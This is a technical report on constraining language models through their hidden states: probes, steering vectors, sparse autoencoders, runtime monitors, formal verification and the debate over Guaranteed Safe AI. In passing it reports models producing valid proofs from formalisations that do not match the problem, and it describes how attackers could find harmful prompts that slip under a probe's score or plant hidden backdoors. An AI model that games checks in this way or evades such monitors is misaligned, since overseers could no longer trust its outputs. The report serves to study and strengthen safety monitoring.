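# Constraining a model through its internal representations: methods, guarantees and limits

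## The idea and the background it needs

Constraining a model through its internal representations means monitoring the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output and keeping them within a set that the designers chose beforehand. These methods act while the network is computing, whereas a text filter examines the prompt or the finished answer. They are now usually applied to large language models, though the oldest were applied to image classifiers.

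*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) applied the idea to toxicity. The experiment gave language models the first ten words of online comments to continue. After every layer beyond the eighth, a small classifier scored the model's current internal vector for toxicity. If the score was above the permitted range, the method added a correction just large enough to bring it back to the limit, then passed the corrected vector to the next layer. Otherwise, it left the vector unchanged. The method did not change the model's weights.

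A method that constrains internal representations can correct the model before it produces the next word. The condition it places on a vector can also be checked by arithmetic, for example by computing whether a score is below 0.005, whereas a computer has no comparable way to determine whether a paragraph is toxic. But this check covers only the score, and it takes separate evidence to show that vectors with low scores lead to harmless text.

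### How a transformer produces a token

Modern language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then sends the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

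$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the update from attention and $m_\ell$ is the update from the feed-forward network. At any depth, the vector equals the original embedding plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector $h_\ell$ is also called the token's hidden state at that layer, and many papers call it an activation. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

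Since layers only add, information in the residual stream persists until a later layer cancels it. A correction after layer 10 carries forward by default, but layer 11 may add back what the correction removed. Consistent with this, Cheng and Amo Alonso found that intervening at many layers worked better than intervening at one. The individual coordinates of a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore usually study directions and regions in the space of hidden states rather than individual coordinates.

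In attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole text so far (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). The model generates the next token from that position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the final steps: an "unembedding" matrix converts the last hidden state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Some systems take the most probable token instead. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

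A hidden state influences later text in two ways. It shapes the choice of the next token, which becomes part of the input, and attention at later positions also uses it directly. Correcting a hidden state can therefore change what the model writes twenty tokens later, even if the next token stays the same. Even the final hidden state determines only the probabilities from which the next token is randomly drawn, so a strict condition on hidden states can still allow an unlikely bad word.

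### Probes, steering vectors, features and circuits

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. They run the model on labelled texts, record a hidden state for each (often the last token's, for the reason above) and fit the probe to the labels. Most probes are linear and compute $\nu(w^\top h)$, where $w$ is a learned direction and $\nu$ is a function such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and look at the output.

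A steering vector is a vector that one adds to a model's hidden states during a run to shift its behaviour. Activation Addition (ActAdd), published by Turner and colleagues in 2023, gets one from a pair of prompts, without labelled data. For example, the user runs the model on "hate" and on "love", subtracts the "hate" hidden states from the "love" hidden states, and adds the difference to the hidden states of whatever text the model is processing.

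A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a learned list, which has many more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. Its encoder computes one number per direction, a penalty during training keeps almost all of these numbers at zero, and its decoder adds up the directions with nonzero numbers to approximate the original vector. The directions are called features, and an automatic procedure labels each one by summarising the texts that activate it. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Ladner and Althoff (2026) stress in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who interprets SAE features is interpreting a substitute for the model, so the interpretation is only as good as the substitute's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model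 computes.

Circuits concern the computation that produces the states. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph, made up of components, such as neurons or attention heads, that researchers think drive one behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by running its components while holding all the others at constant values, then comparing the output with the full model's. If the two agree, the circuit is a candidate explanation of the behaviour.

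### What formal verification adds

The evidence for all four tools usually comes from testing a sample of inputs and finding, for example, that the probe was right or that the circuit agreed with the model. Hadad and colleagues warn that a circuit that matches the model on a finite set of inputs may stop matching it when those inputs change slightly.

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, including inputs no one has tested. The specification states precisely what the property is and which inputs it covers. Hadad and colleagues write it as two conditions, one on inputs and one describing unsafe outputs. The task is to decide whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. A verifier is a program that attempts to decide this. The verifiers relevant here are sound, meaning that they never declare a false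 property proven, though they may fail to prove a true one.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, describes a toy network small enough to verify by hand. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and chooses between two classes. The neurons of its first hidden layer compute $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$. If the first of these values is positive and the second is zero, the weights of the next layer force its two values to be $0.5(x_1-x_2)$ and $0$. The score for class 1 is then $0.5(x_1-x_2)$ and the score for class 2 is the negative of that, so class 1 wins. This argument holds for all of the infinitely many pairs with $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Ideally, we could prove statements of the same form about language models, showing that if the hidden state lies in a certain region, the output has a certain property.

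Patterns learned from data carry no such assurance. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts rules of the same kind from a network that classifies handwritten digits. One rule for the digit 2 held for all 917 training images that matched it, but its precision on held-out images was 94.66%. An adversarial attack searches for an input that makes the system fail. As Ladner and Althoff explain, finding one shows that failures can be at least that bad, but it cannot rule out worse ones. A verifier computes an upper bound on how badly the system can fail on any input in the set. The true worst case lies between the two, and the gap can be wide.

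A proof also covers only the inputs in its set, so the size of that set matters as much as whether the proof succeeds. The proving routine in *Prophecy* first tries to prove the rule on the whole region that the matching training inputs span. If the solver fails, the routine shrinks the region, in the last resort to a single recorded input, where the proof is certain to succeed but has little value. Verifiers also do not yet scale to a full language model, according to Ladner and Althoff, whose own results concern one layer at a time.

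### Signal, region and action

Nearly every method in this field has the same three ingredients. There is a signal $s(h)$, some quantity computed from the hidden state. There is an allowed region $C$, the set of hidden states that the designers permit. And there is an action for the case where $h$ leaves $C$. A latent constraint is the rule that these make up together. In the toxicity experiment the signal is the probe's score, the allowed region is

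$$C = \{\,h : \alpha_{\min} \le s(h) \le \alpha_{\max}\,\}$$

for limits that the user picks, and the action is to add a correction. The signal could equally be an SAE feature, or the hidden state itself with no summary at all.

The kind of guarantee depends on the action taken. Correcting the hidden state determines where it ends up, but gives the later layers a vector that the model did not produce. Stopping the run or issuing a warning leaves the computation unchanged, but the user doesn't get an answer. Retraining the model can make its hidden states leave the region less often. Because retraining happens in advance, it guarantees nothing about a new input without an additional proof or run-time check.

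Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control, which is useful throughout this report. They use "steering" for methods that bias hidden states or outputs towards a desired result without guaranteeing it. ActAdd, for example, adds the same vector at the same strength whether or not the text needs it. Control enforces a constraint, so that the representation or the output provably lies in a specified set of acceptable values. They complain that the literature often conflates the two.

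They guarantee control only of hidden states. After the intervention, the probe's score lies in the chosen range, and this follows from the algebra regardless of what the probe measures. The guarantee extends to the text only if the probe is correct at every hidden state the model can reach and has been learned perfectly from data. They concede that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. In their experiments, the probe scores landed in the permitted range for every model and task. Toxic continuations became less frequent as the limit tightened, but some remained at the strictest settings. The method therefore controlled the hidden states but only steered the toxicity of the text, though fairly dependably.

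### Where the methods came from

The scheme was used before language models. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Chih-Hong Cheng (not the Emily Cheng of *LiSeCo*), Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) tried to detect when a vision network for automated driving was operating outside its "comfort zone". They recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image, and stored these patterns by class. When the network was in operation, a monitor raised a warning if the current pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than $\gamma$ neurons.

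On handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With $\gamma = 0$, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and 10.70% of those were errors. With $\gamma = 2$, it flagged only 0.6%, and 31.66% of those were errors. The monitor therefore caught about two thirds of the network's mistakes at $\gamma = 0$ and about a sixth at $\gamma = 2$. A warning guaranteed that training had produced no sufficiently similar pattern in the hidden states, but not that the network had misclassified the image. Even at $\gamma = 2$, the network had classified more than two thirds of the flagged images correctly.

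Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, replaced on/off patterns with ranges. For each class, they grouped the hidden-layer vectors from training into clusters and drew the tightest box around each cluster. If a new vector fell outside every box for the predicted class, the monitor output "do not know". By construction, the monitor accepts every input used to build it. They acknowledge that acceptance proves little, because a box also contains points that no training input produced, and an unfamiliar object's vector may be one of them. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) treats ranges and on/off patterns as two versions of one construction.

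Property inference tries to establish the link to the output that the monitors lacked. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues searched for on/off patterns like those in the toy network above, where every input that produces the pattern gets the same given output, and used a solver to prove that this holds. They applied the method to digit recognition and to a network modelling a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Where a proof would have taken too much computation, they tested the patterns on held-out data instead. The later tool *Prophecy* extends the patterns from on/off conditions to numerical thresholds.

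Steering of language models developed largely apart from this work. An early method, Plug and Play (Dathathri and colleagues, 2019), used backpropagation to compute a change to the hidden states at every layer, which made generation slow. Methods from 2023, such as ActAdd, computed their vectors in advance and so added almost no computation at run time. Also in 2023, researchers applied control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system's trajectory within bounds, to language models. Soatto and colleagues applied it to text generation, and Bhargava and colleagues used it to study prompting. In 2024 Cheng and Amo Alonso applied it to the hidden states themselves, treating a hidden state's passage through the layers as a trajectory and the correction at each layer as a control input.

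## Stating the property and choosing a kind of guarantee

The proof for *LiSeCo* concerns a score inside the model, while Gopinath and colleagues proved facts about a network's predictions. Both are guarantees, but different observations would refute them. Designers therefore have to decide which inputs the guarantee should cover, what they are willing to assume, and whether a single counterexample should count against it.

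The table lists six kinds of guarantee. In it, $h$ is a hidden state, $C$ is the allowed region, $x$ is an input and $D$ is a probability distribution over inputs.

| Guarantee | Statement | Assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited state | For every $h$, the edited state $E(h)$ lies in $C$ | $C$ is not empty, and the code carries out the edit without significant rounding error | One $h$ for which $E(h)$ lies outside $C$ |
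| Trajectory | For every start $h_0$ in $C$ and every step $t$, $h_t$ lies in $C$, if each state follows from the last by a rule $f$ | The rule $f$ describes the real network, within a stated error | A real run that leaves $C$ |
| Every input | For every $x$ in a set $B$, the output has the property | The verifier is sound and analyses the network that actually runs | One $x$ in $B$ whose output lacks the property |
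| Average | The average score over $D$ is at least $b$ | $D$ matches the inputs in use | A true average below $b$; one bad output is not enough |
| Failure rate | With confidence $1-\delta$, the probability of failure over $D$ is at most $p$ | The test inputs are independent draws from $D$, and the tester recognises failures | A larger sample from $D$ with clearly more failures than $p$ allows |
| Unreadable concept | No predictor in a class $G$ predicts the concept from the edited states better than the best constant guess | The states and labels come from the distribution in use | A predictor in $G$ that does better; one outside $G$ does not count |

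Guarantees about edited states, trajectories and unreadable concepts apply only to hidden states, while guarantees about every input, averages and failure rates can apply to the text. Applying them to the text requires someone to define the property it should have.

Barrier-function methods such as BarrierSteer aim for the trajectory guarantee, which depends on a model $f$ of how one hidden state leads to the next. If a real run leaves $C$, the theorem may still be correct about $f$, in which case the guarantee failed because $f$ does not describe the network.

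An average or a failure rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in one type of prompt. A model with a proven average accuracy of 99%, the sort of bound that compact proofs provide, might fail on every prompt of one rare type. An attacker can then send only prompts of that type, and $D$ no longer describes what the model receives.

Confidence also matters. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass this test about 37% of the time, so the test supports their conclusion with only about 63% confidence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also note that the conclusion may stop holding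 if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

Concept-erasure methods aim for the last guarantee in the table, usually with linear predictors as the class $G$. A nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept. For example, suppose a concept is present exactly when two coordinates of the hidden state have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common and symmetric around zero. A linear predictor with squared error can then do no better than a constant guess, but a small nonlinear network can predict the concept perfectly. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use the concept.

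### From the hidden state to the text

Suppose that a theorem places the hidden state in $C$. Three more premises have to hold before anyone can conclude that the text is harmless:

1. The signal tracks the concept. If the score is within its limit, the hidden state does not represent the concept that the designers had in mind.
2. The concept is what matters for harm. Text that does not express the concept is harmless.
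3. The later computation respects the constraint. If the constrained hidden state does not represent the concept, the text does not express it either.

An invented example shows how each premise can fail. A pharmacy runs a chat assistant whose hidden state after layer 10 consists of two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. Its designers want to stop it from advising anyone to take more than the safe dose of a medicine. Their probe computes $s(h) = h_1$, and the allowed region is $C = \{h : h_1 \le 1\}$. If $h_1$ is above 1, the correction sets it to 1 and leaves $h_2$ unchanged. The theorem is that $h_1$ is at most 1 after the correction, for every possible input. This is obviously true, and it remains true throughout the example.

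First, the signal can fail to track the concept. Suppose that all the dangerous examples in the probe's training data contained the word "overdose", and that $h_1$ responds to that word. A customer with a bad headache asks about "doubling up". The hidden state is $(0.2,\,3)$, and the information about the dose is in the large second number. The score is well within the limit, so the system makes no correction and the assistant recommends a double dose.

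Now suppose the designers fix the probe, so that $h_1$ perfectly measures advice to exceed a dose. Another customer asks whether it is safe to take two common medicines together, and the assistant says yes, although they interact badly. Each dose is normal, so the concept is absent ($h_1 = 0$), as the designers intended, but the text is still harmful because they chose too narrow a concept.

Finally, suppose the probe is perfect and excessive doses are the only possible harm. A prompt produces the state $(4,\,3)$, which the method corrects to $(1,\,3)$. Layer 11, which the theorem does not cover, then adds the second number to the first, giving $(4,\,3)$ again, and the assistant gives the advice that the correction should have prevented. Attention could have the same effect by copying the information to a later position from an earlier token that the method had not constrained.

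If the hidden state is in $C$ but the text is harmful, at least one of the premises has failed for that text. The rate of harmful text is therefore at most the sum of the rates at which the premises fail. If those rates were 1%, 2% and 5%, at most 8% of texts would be harmful. The theorem never fails, so it adds nothing to this sum, and a more exact correction would not lower the bound. At least one premise must have failed for each toxic continuation that remained in Cheng and Amo Alonso's experiments, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

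### Why "harmful" is hard to specify

Experiments can test whether a signal tracks a concept, but deciding whether it is the right concept is harder, because concepts such as "harmful" have no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a robust definition would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network, which is difficult if the network is a black box. "Harm" would remain vague in either case, since people disagree about whether some outcomes harm anyone.

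Designers can instead use a proxy that is easier to define and measure, such as a probe's score. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match our judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. With a latent constraint, the optimisation might come from an attacker who searches for harmful prompts with low scores, or from training that rewards the model for low scores. A probe that is accurate on ordinary text can therefore still be a bad specification.

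One way to make the problem smaller is to use a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety without being necessary. The pharmacy could forbid its assistant to mention any quantity of any medicine, and a program could check this rule using a list of words and numerals. The assistant could not then answer many reasonable questions, and it could still approve a dangerous combination. Another way is to specify safety for a whole system rather than the network inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can formalise safety for an autonomous car even where one cannot formalise what its object detector should do. The pharmacy's ordering software could likewise reject any order above the maximum dose, whatever the assistant had written.

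Even when people agree on a requirement in words, somebody has to translate it into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of work on specifying and verifying language-model agents, calls specification the bottleneck. When language models translated descriptions from one benchmark into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct.

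A proof checker does not catch such mistakes, because it receives only the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 reasoning problems, for which the models defined the predicates and axioms themselves. The models could produce valid proofs from formalisations that did not match the original problem. Detecting these mismatches was also unreliable. The study used a language model as the judge, which missed a manipulated premise in one case. The paper suggests that steering hidden states might push models towards faithful translations, but the specification would then depend on another internal signal that someone would have to validate.

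### Specifications written in learned concepts

If people cannot define a concept, they may be able to borrow a definition from a network that has learned it. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, do this for image classifiers, where the same problem arises because nobody can define "truck" in terms of pixels. Their specification language, Con<sub>spec</sub>, has two basic statements. One is that the classifier predicts a certain class. The other is that one concept is more strongly present in the image than another. A developer combines these with "and", "or" and "not", and can write, for example:

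$$\text{predict}(\textit{truck}) \Rightarrow \textit{wheels} > \textit{ears}$$

One specification requires that whenever a classifier predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. In other words, the model should predict "truck" for the right reasons. A function $rep$ defines how strongly each concept is present in each image. A classifier satisfies the specification, relative to $rep$ and a set of images $B$, if the statement is true for every image in $B$. This is an every-input guarantee in which the property itself contains learned parts.

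Mangal and colleagues built $rep$ from CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same vector space. For the concept "metallic", they averaged the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction $q$. They measured the strength of the concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between $q$ and the image's vector. The classifier under test was a separate network, a ResNet18, so they fitted a map $z = Mw + d$ from its hidden state $w$ to the vector $z$ that CLIP would produce for the same image.

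With this map, comparing two concepts takes only linear arithmetic. Both cosines contain the factor $1/\lVert z\rVert$, which cancels, so wheels are stronger than ears exactly when

$$(Mw+d)\cdot\left(\frac{q_{\textit{wheels}}}{\lVert q_{\textit{wheels}}\rVert}-\frac{q_{\textit{ears}}}{\lVert q_{\textit{ears}}\rVert}\right) > 0$$

The final stage of the classifier was a single linear layer, so the condition "the classifier predicts truck" is also a set of linear inequalities in $w$. A solver can search a box of hidden states for a $w$ that the classifier labels "truck" but violates the comparison. If no such $w$ exists, the specification holds throughout the box. Each search took less than a few seconds because it did not involve the many layers that turn pixels into $w$.

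Ideally, the box would contain only the hidden states of realistic images, but nobody knows how to describe that set exactly. Covering every possible input would be too demanding, because most arrays of pixels are not meaningful images and would yield useless counterexamples. In one version, Mangal and colleagues set the box's bounds to the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the images that the classifier assigned to a class. In another, they used only the correctly classified images.

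They also tested $rep$ itself. They used human annotations of 18 attributes to derive 522 comparisons that should hold for images of particular classes, such as wheels ranking above wings for trucks. On test images of trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except those involving the concept "text". The map between the two networks was imperfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.786 on test data. CLIP classified one photograph of a plane correctly, but the ResNet18 classified it as a ship, as did CLIP's classification rule when applied to the mapped vector.

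Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is sound only with respect to the interpretation that $rep$ provides. Critics can object that the verification is then no longer formal. If "wheels" means whatever lies along a certain direction in CLIP's vector space, the theorem is about that direction and may have little to do with wheels. Defenders can concede this and reply that the proof still narrows what a user has to trust. Instead of trusting how the classifier treats every image in the set, she has to trust the solver, the coverage of the box, and the match between $rep$ and the ordinary meaning of two words. She can test that match on photographs, and the same $rep$ serves for hundreds of specifications.

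The reply works well for ordinary images. The box contains points that no photograph would produce, but they do not weaken a successful proof. At worst, they cause the solver to report a meaningless counterexample. Unusual images are more of a problem, particularly those designed by an attacker. The proof covers them if their hidden states fall inside the box, but tests on ordinary photographs give little reason to think that the "wheels" direction still represents wheels there. Language models have the same problem when a probe or an SAE feature takes the place of $rep$, because a proof can cover every hidden state in a region even though the signal's meaning has only been tested on a sample.

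### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover the effects of a network's output as well as the output itself. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas people often care about outcomes. A theorem about a latent constraint may not cover even the network's output.

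They argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance, because an attacker may be better at finding flaws than the testers were. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could have planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component of Guaranteed Safe AI. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything that humans might want, in all contexts). Level 3 is a hand-written specification of a limited property. Level 4 is a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms, and Con<sub>spec</sub> fits that description. On the scale for verifiers, level 1 is ad hoc testing, level 5 is automated testing that also looks at internal states,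 and level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. In their view, strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the method gives a measure of how much it has left uncovered when it stops after a finite time.

They also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, so the proof is useful mainly over short periods unless the world model is extremely accurate.

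Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that the scheme achieves much. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software against general properties, and supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio. The talk distinguishes the properties we want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and argues that each gap between them is hard to close. In a Guaranteed Safe AI system, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only shifts the problem to the world model, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Like Ladner and Althoff, Hatfield-Dodds notes that verifiers cannot yet handle large models, and adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers may be irrelevant to the program that runs.

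*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a forum post defending *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that guarantees are always relative to a model. It argues that the model has to be accurate but not exact. A model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on that limit without the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. The post also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker kind of proof shows that an estimate would converge to a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. If observations during use don't match the model, a monitor can switch the system to a more cautious policy.

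Overapproximation is convincing for temperatures but much less so for conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. But somebody might react to almost any text in a way that leads to harm. Including all such reactions in the set would rule out almost all text, while omitting them would make the model of human behaviour unsound. The critics are therefore more persuasive about a chatbot's harmlessness, at least until someone finds a set that avoids both problems, while the defence is stronger for machinery with known physics.

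The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without that work. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof, and its applications now start with cybersecurity. This takes it towards software, where precise specifications are more feasible, though neither document presents the change as a concession to critics. Hatfield-Dodds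 broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety.

Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would then focus on auditing those. The defence of concept-based specifications rests on the same premise, that a small number of explicit assumptions is easier to check than the behaviour of a whole network.

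### Universal claims over bounded domains

Interpretability researchers can aim for a guarantee that is stronger than a list of test results but weaker than a proof that a model never produces harmful output. They can precisely define a set of prompts and prove a claim about all of them. For example, they might prove that no prompt in the set activates a forbidden feature, or that a certain path through the network cannot bypass a guard component unless a particular feature is active. Engineers already treat large programs this way. They can prove that a specific routine never corrupts memory, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash.

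On this view, interpretability is meant to make models debuggable. Researchers would first find the mechanism behind a failure, then search the set for prompts that produce the failure without the mechanism or activate the mechanism without the failure. Next, they would alter the mechanism and prove that the change removes the failure and preserves the model's other behaviour throughout the set. The explanation need not be the only possible one, as long as the search would find any other way the model could produce the same failure.

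Proving a property over a bounded set of prompts is more realistic than proving global harmlessness, and a single prompt can refute a false claim. Such proofs are still a long way off for large models, because even a bounded set can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of exactly ten tokens. Nobody can run them all, so a proof has to cover many at once, and the standard attention mechanism makes that hard for solvers. Proponents suggest designing models with attention mechanisms that are easier to verify, but proofs about those models would not apply to the ones already in use.

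Limiting the prompts does not remove the need to validate the signal, because a forbidden feature still needs an interpretation, just as "wheels" did. The limit also has to hold in use. A system that fills in a fixed template can enforce it by rejecting any prompt outside the set before the model runs, but a general chatbot can't, because it has to accept whatever its users type.

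## Choosing an internal signal and testing what it measures

Every latent constraint uses a signal $s(h)$ to determine whether a hidden state is allowed. The five main kinds of signal differ in the data they need, the compute they use during a run and the constraints they permit.

| Signal | Data needed | Cost at run time | Constraint it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands | One dot product per hidden state | Limits on a score, so the region has flat edges and the nearest allowed state has a formula |
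| Difference of means | Labelled texts, often a hundred or so | One dot product per hidden state | The same, along a different direction |
| Nonlinear probe | Labelled texts, usually more of them | One small network per hidden state | A curved region, possibly in several pieces; corrections usually need a numerical search |
| SAE feature | A large body of unlabelled text for the SAE, then labels or descriptions to pick the feature | One dot product, or a full encoding if features compete to be active | A limit on one readable feature, or a ban on it |
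| Circuit-level variable | A worked-out account of the computation, and inputs to test it on | Depends on the circuit | Logical conditions on symbols |

### Probes and differences of means

The main expense of a linear probe is its labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. When the task was to tell true statements from false ones, the error for the Qwen2.5 models roughly followed

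$$E = F + (0.5 - F)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad F = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Here $D$ is the number of labels, $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $F$ is the error that remains no matter how many labels are used. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. Larger models need fewer labels to reach the same error.

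These probes combined the hidden states of all layers and had 100,352 weights at that size. A simpler probe on the last token at one layer had 3,584. Both add almost no computation to running the model, but a score that needs every layer is available only after the last layer has run, so it can be used to stop an answer but comes too late to correct an earlier layer.

A direction can also be computed by averaging the hidden states of texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average for texts that do not. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, this was among the best detection methods, with only 144 training examples per concept.

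A linear probe's direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose an activation is $h = (c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best linear probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, which cancels the noise and gives $c$ exactly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, because only the first number depends on the concept. A correction along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which later layers may use for something else. The difference of means is the more common choice for steering, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026).

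Nonlinear probes can detect concepts that linear probes miss, such as the earlier one that is present when two coordinates have the same sign. But their flexibility makes a high score less informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can be accurate by exploiting noise, even if the hidden states contain no information about the concept.

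### SAE features compared with plain probes

To set an SAE feature to a chosen value $v$, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the hidden state, replace the feature's activation $z_f$ with $v$, decode the result and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, so the edit amounts to

$$h' = h + (v - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction in the decoder. This does not guarantee that the feature has the value $v$ afterwards. The encoder measures the feature along a direction of its own, $e_f$. For an active feature, encoding $h'$ gives $v$ only if $e_f \cdot d_f = 1$, which SAE training does not enforce. A constraint on the encoder's output therefore needs a different correction.

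SAE features have also done poorly as detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, across 113 classification tasks. They then selected the method with the best validation result for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were available, they were selected on 14 tasks, but the average test result was slightly worse. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and logistic regression did better when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

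An apparent gain for SAE probes shrank under a fairer comparison. Their win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when the probes could use every token instead of only the last one, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

Wu and colleagues likewise found SAEs uncompetitive at both detection and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the finding on steering. They chose SAE features by matching the features' activations to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting still worked better. But their procedure requires labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they don't need it. If labels are available, a plain probe is the better default for detection. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, and *Position* (2025),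 an essay on their uses, recommends them for this purpose.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

A signal can be accurate because it responds to something that only correlates with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but the feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

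Even if the hidden state represents the concept, later layers may not use that representation. A monitor that only issues warnings can still rely on it, provided that it continues to occur with the concept during deployment. But a correction can work only if it changes something that affects later computation.

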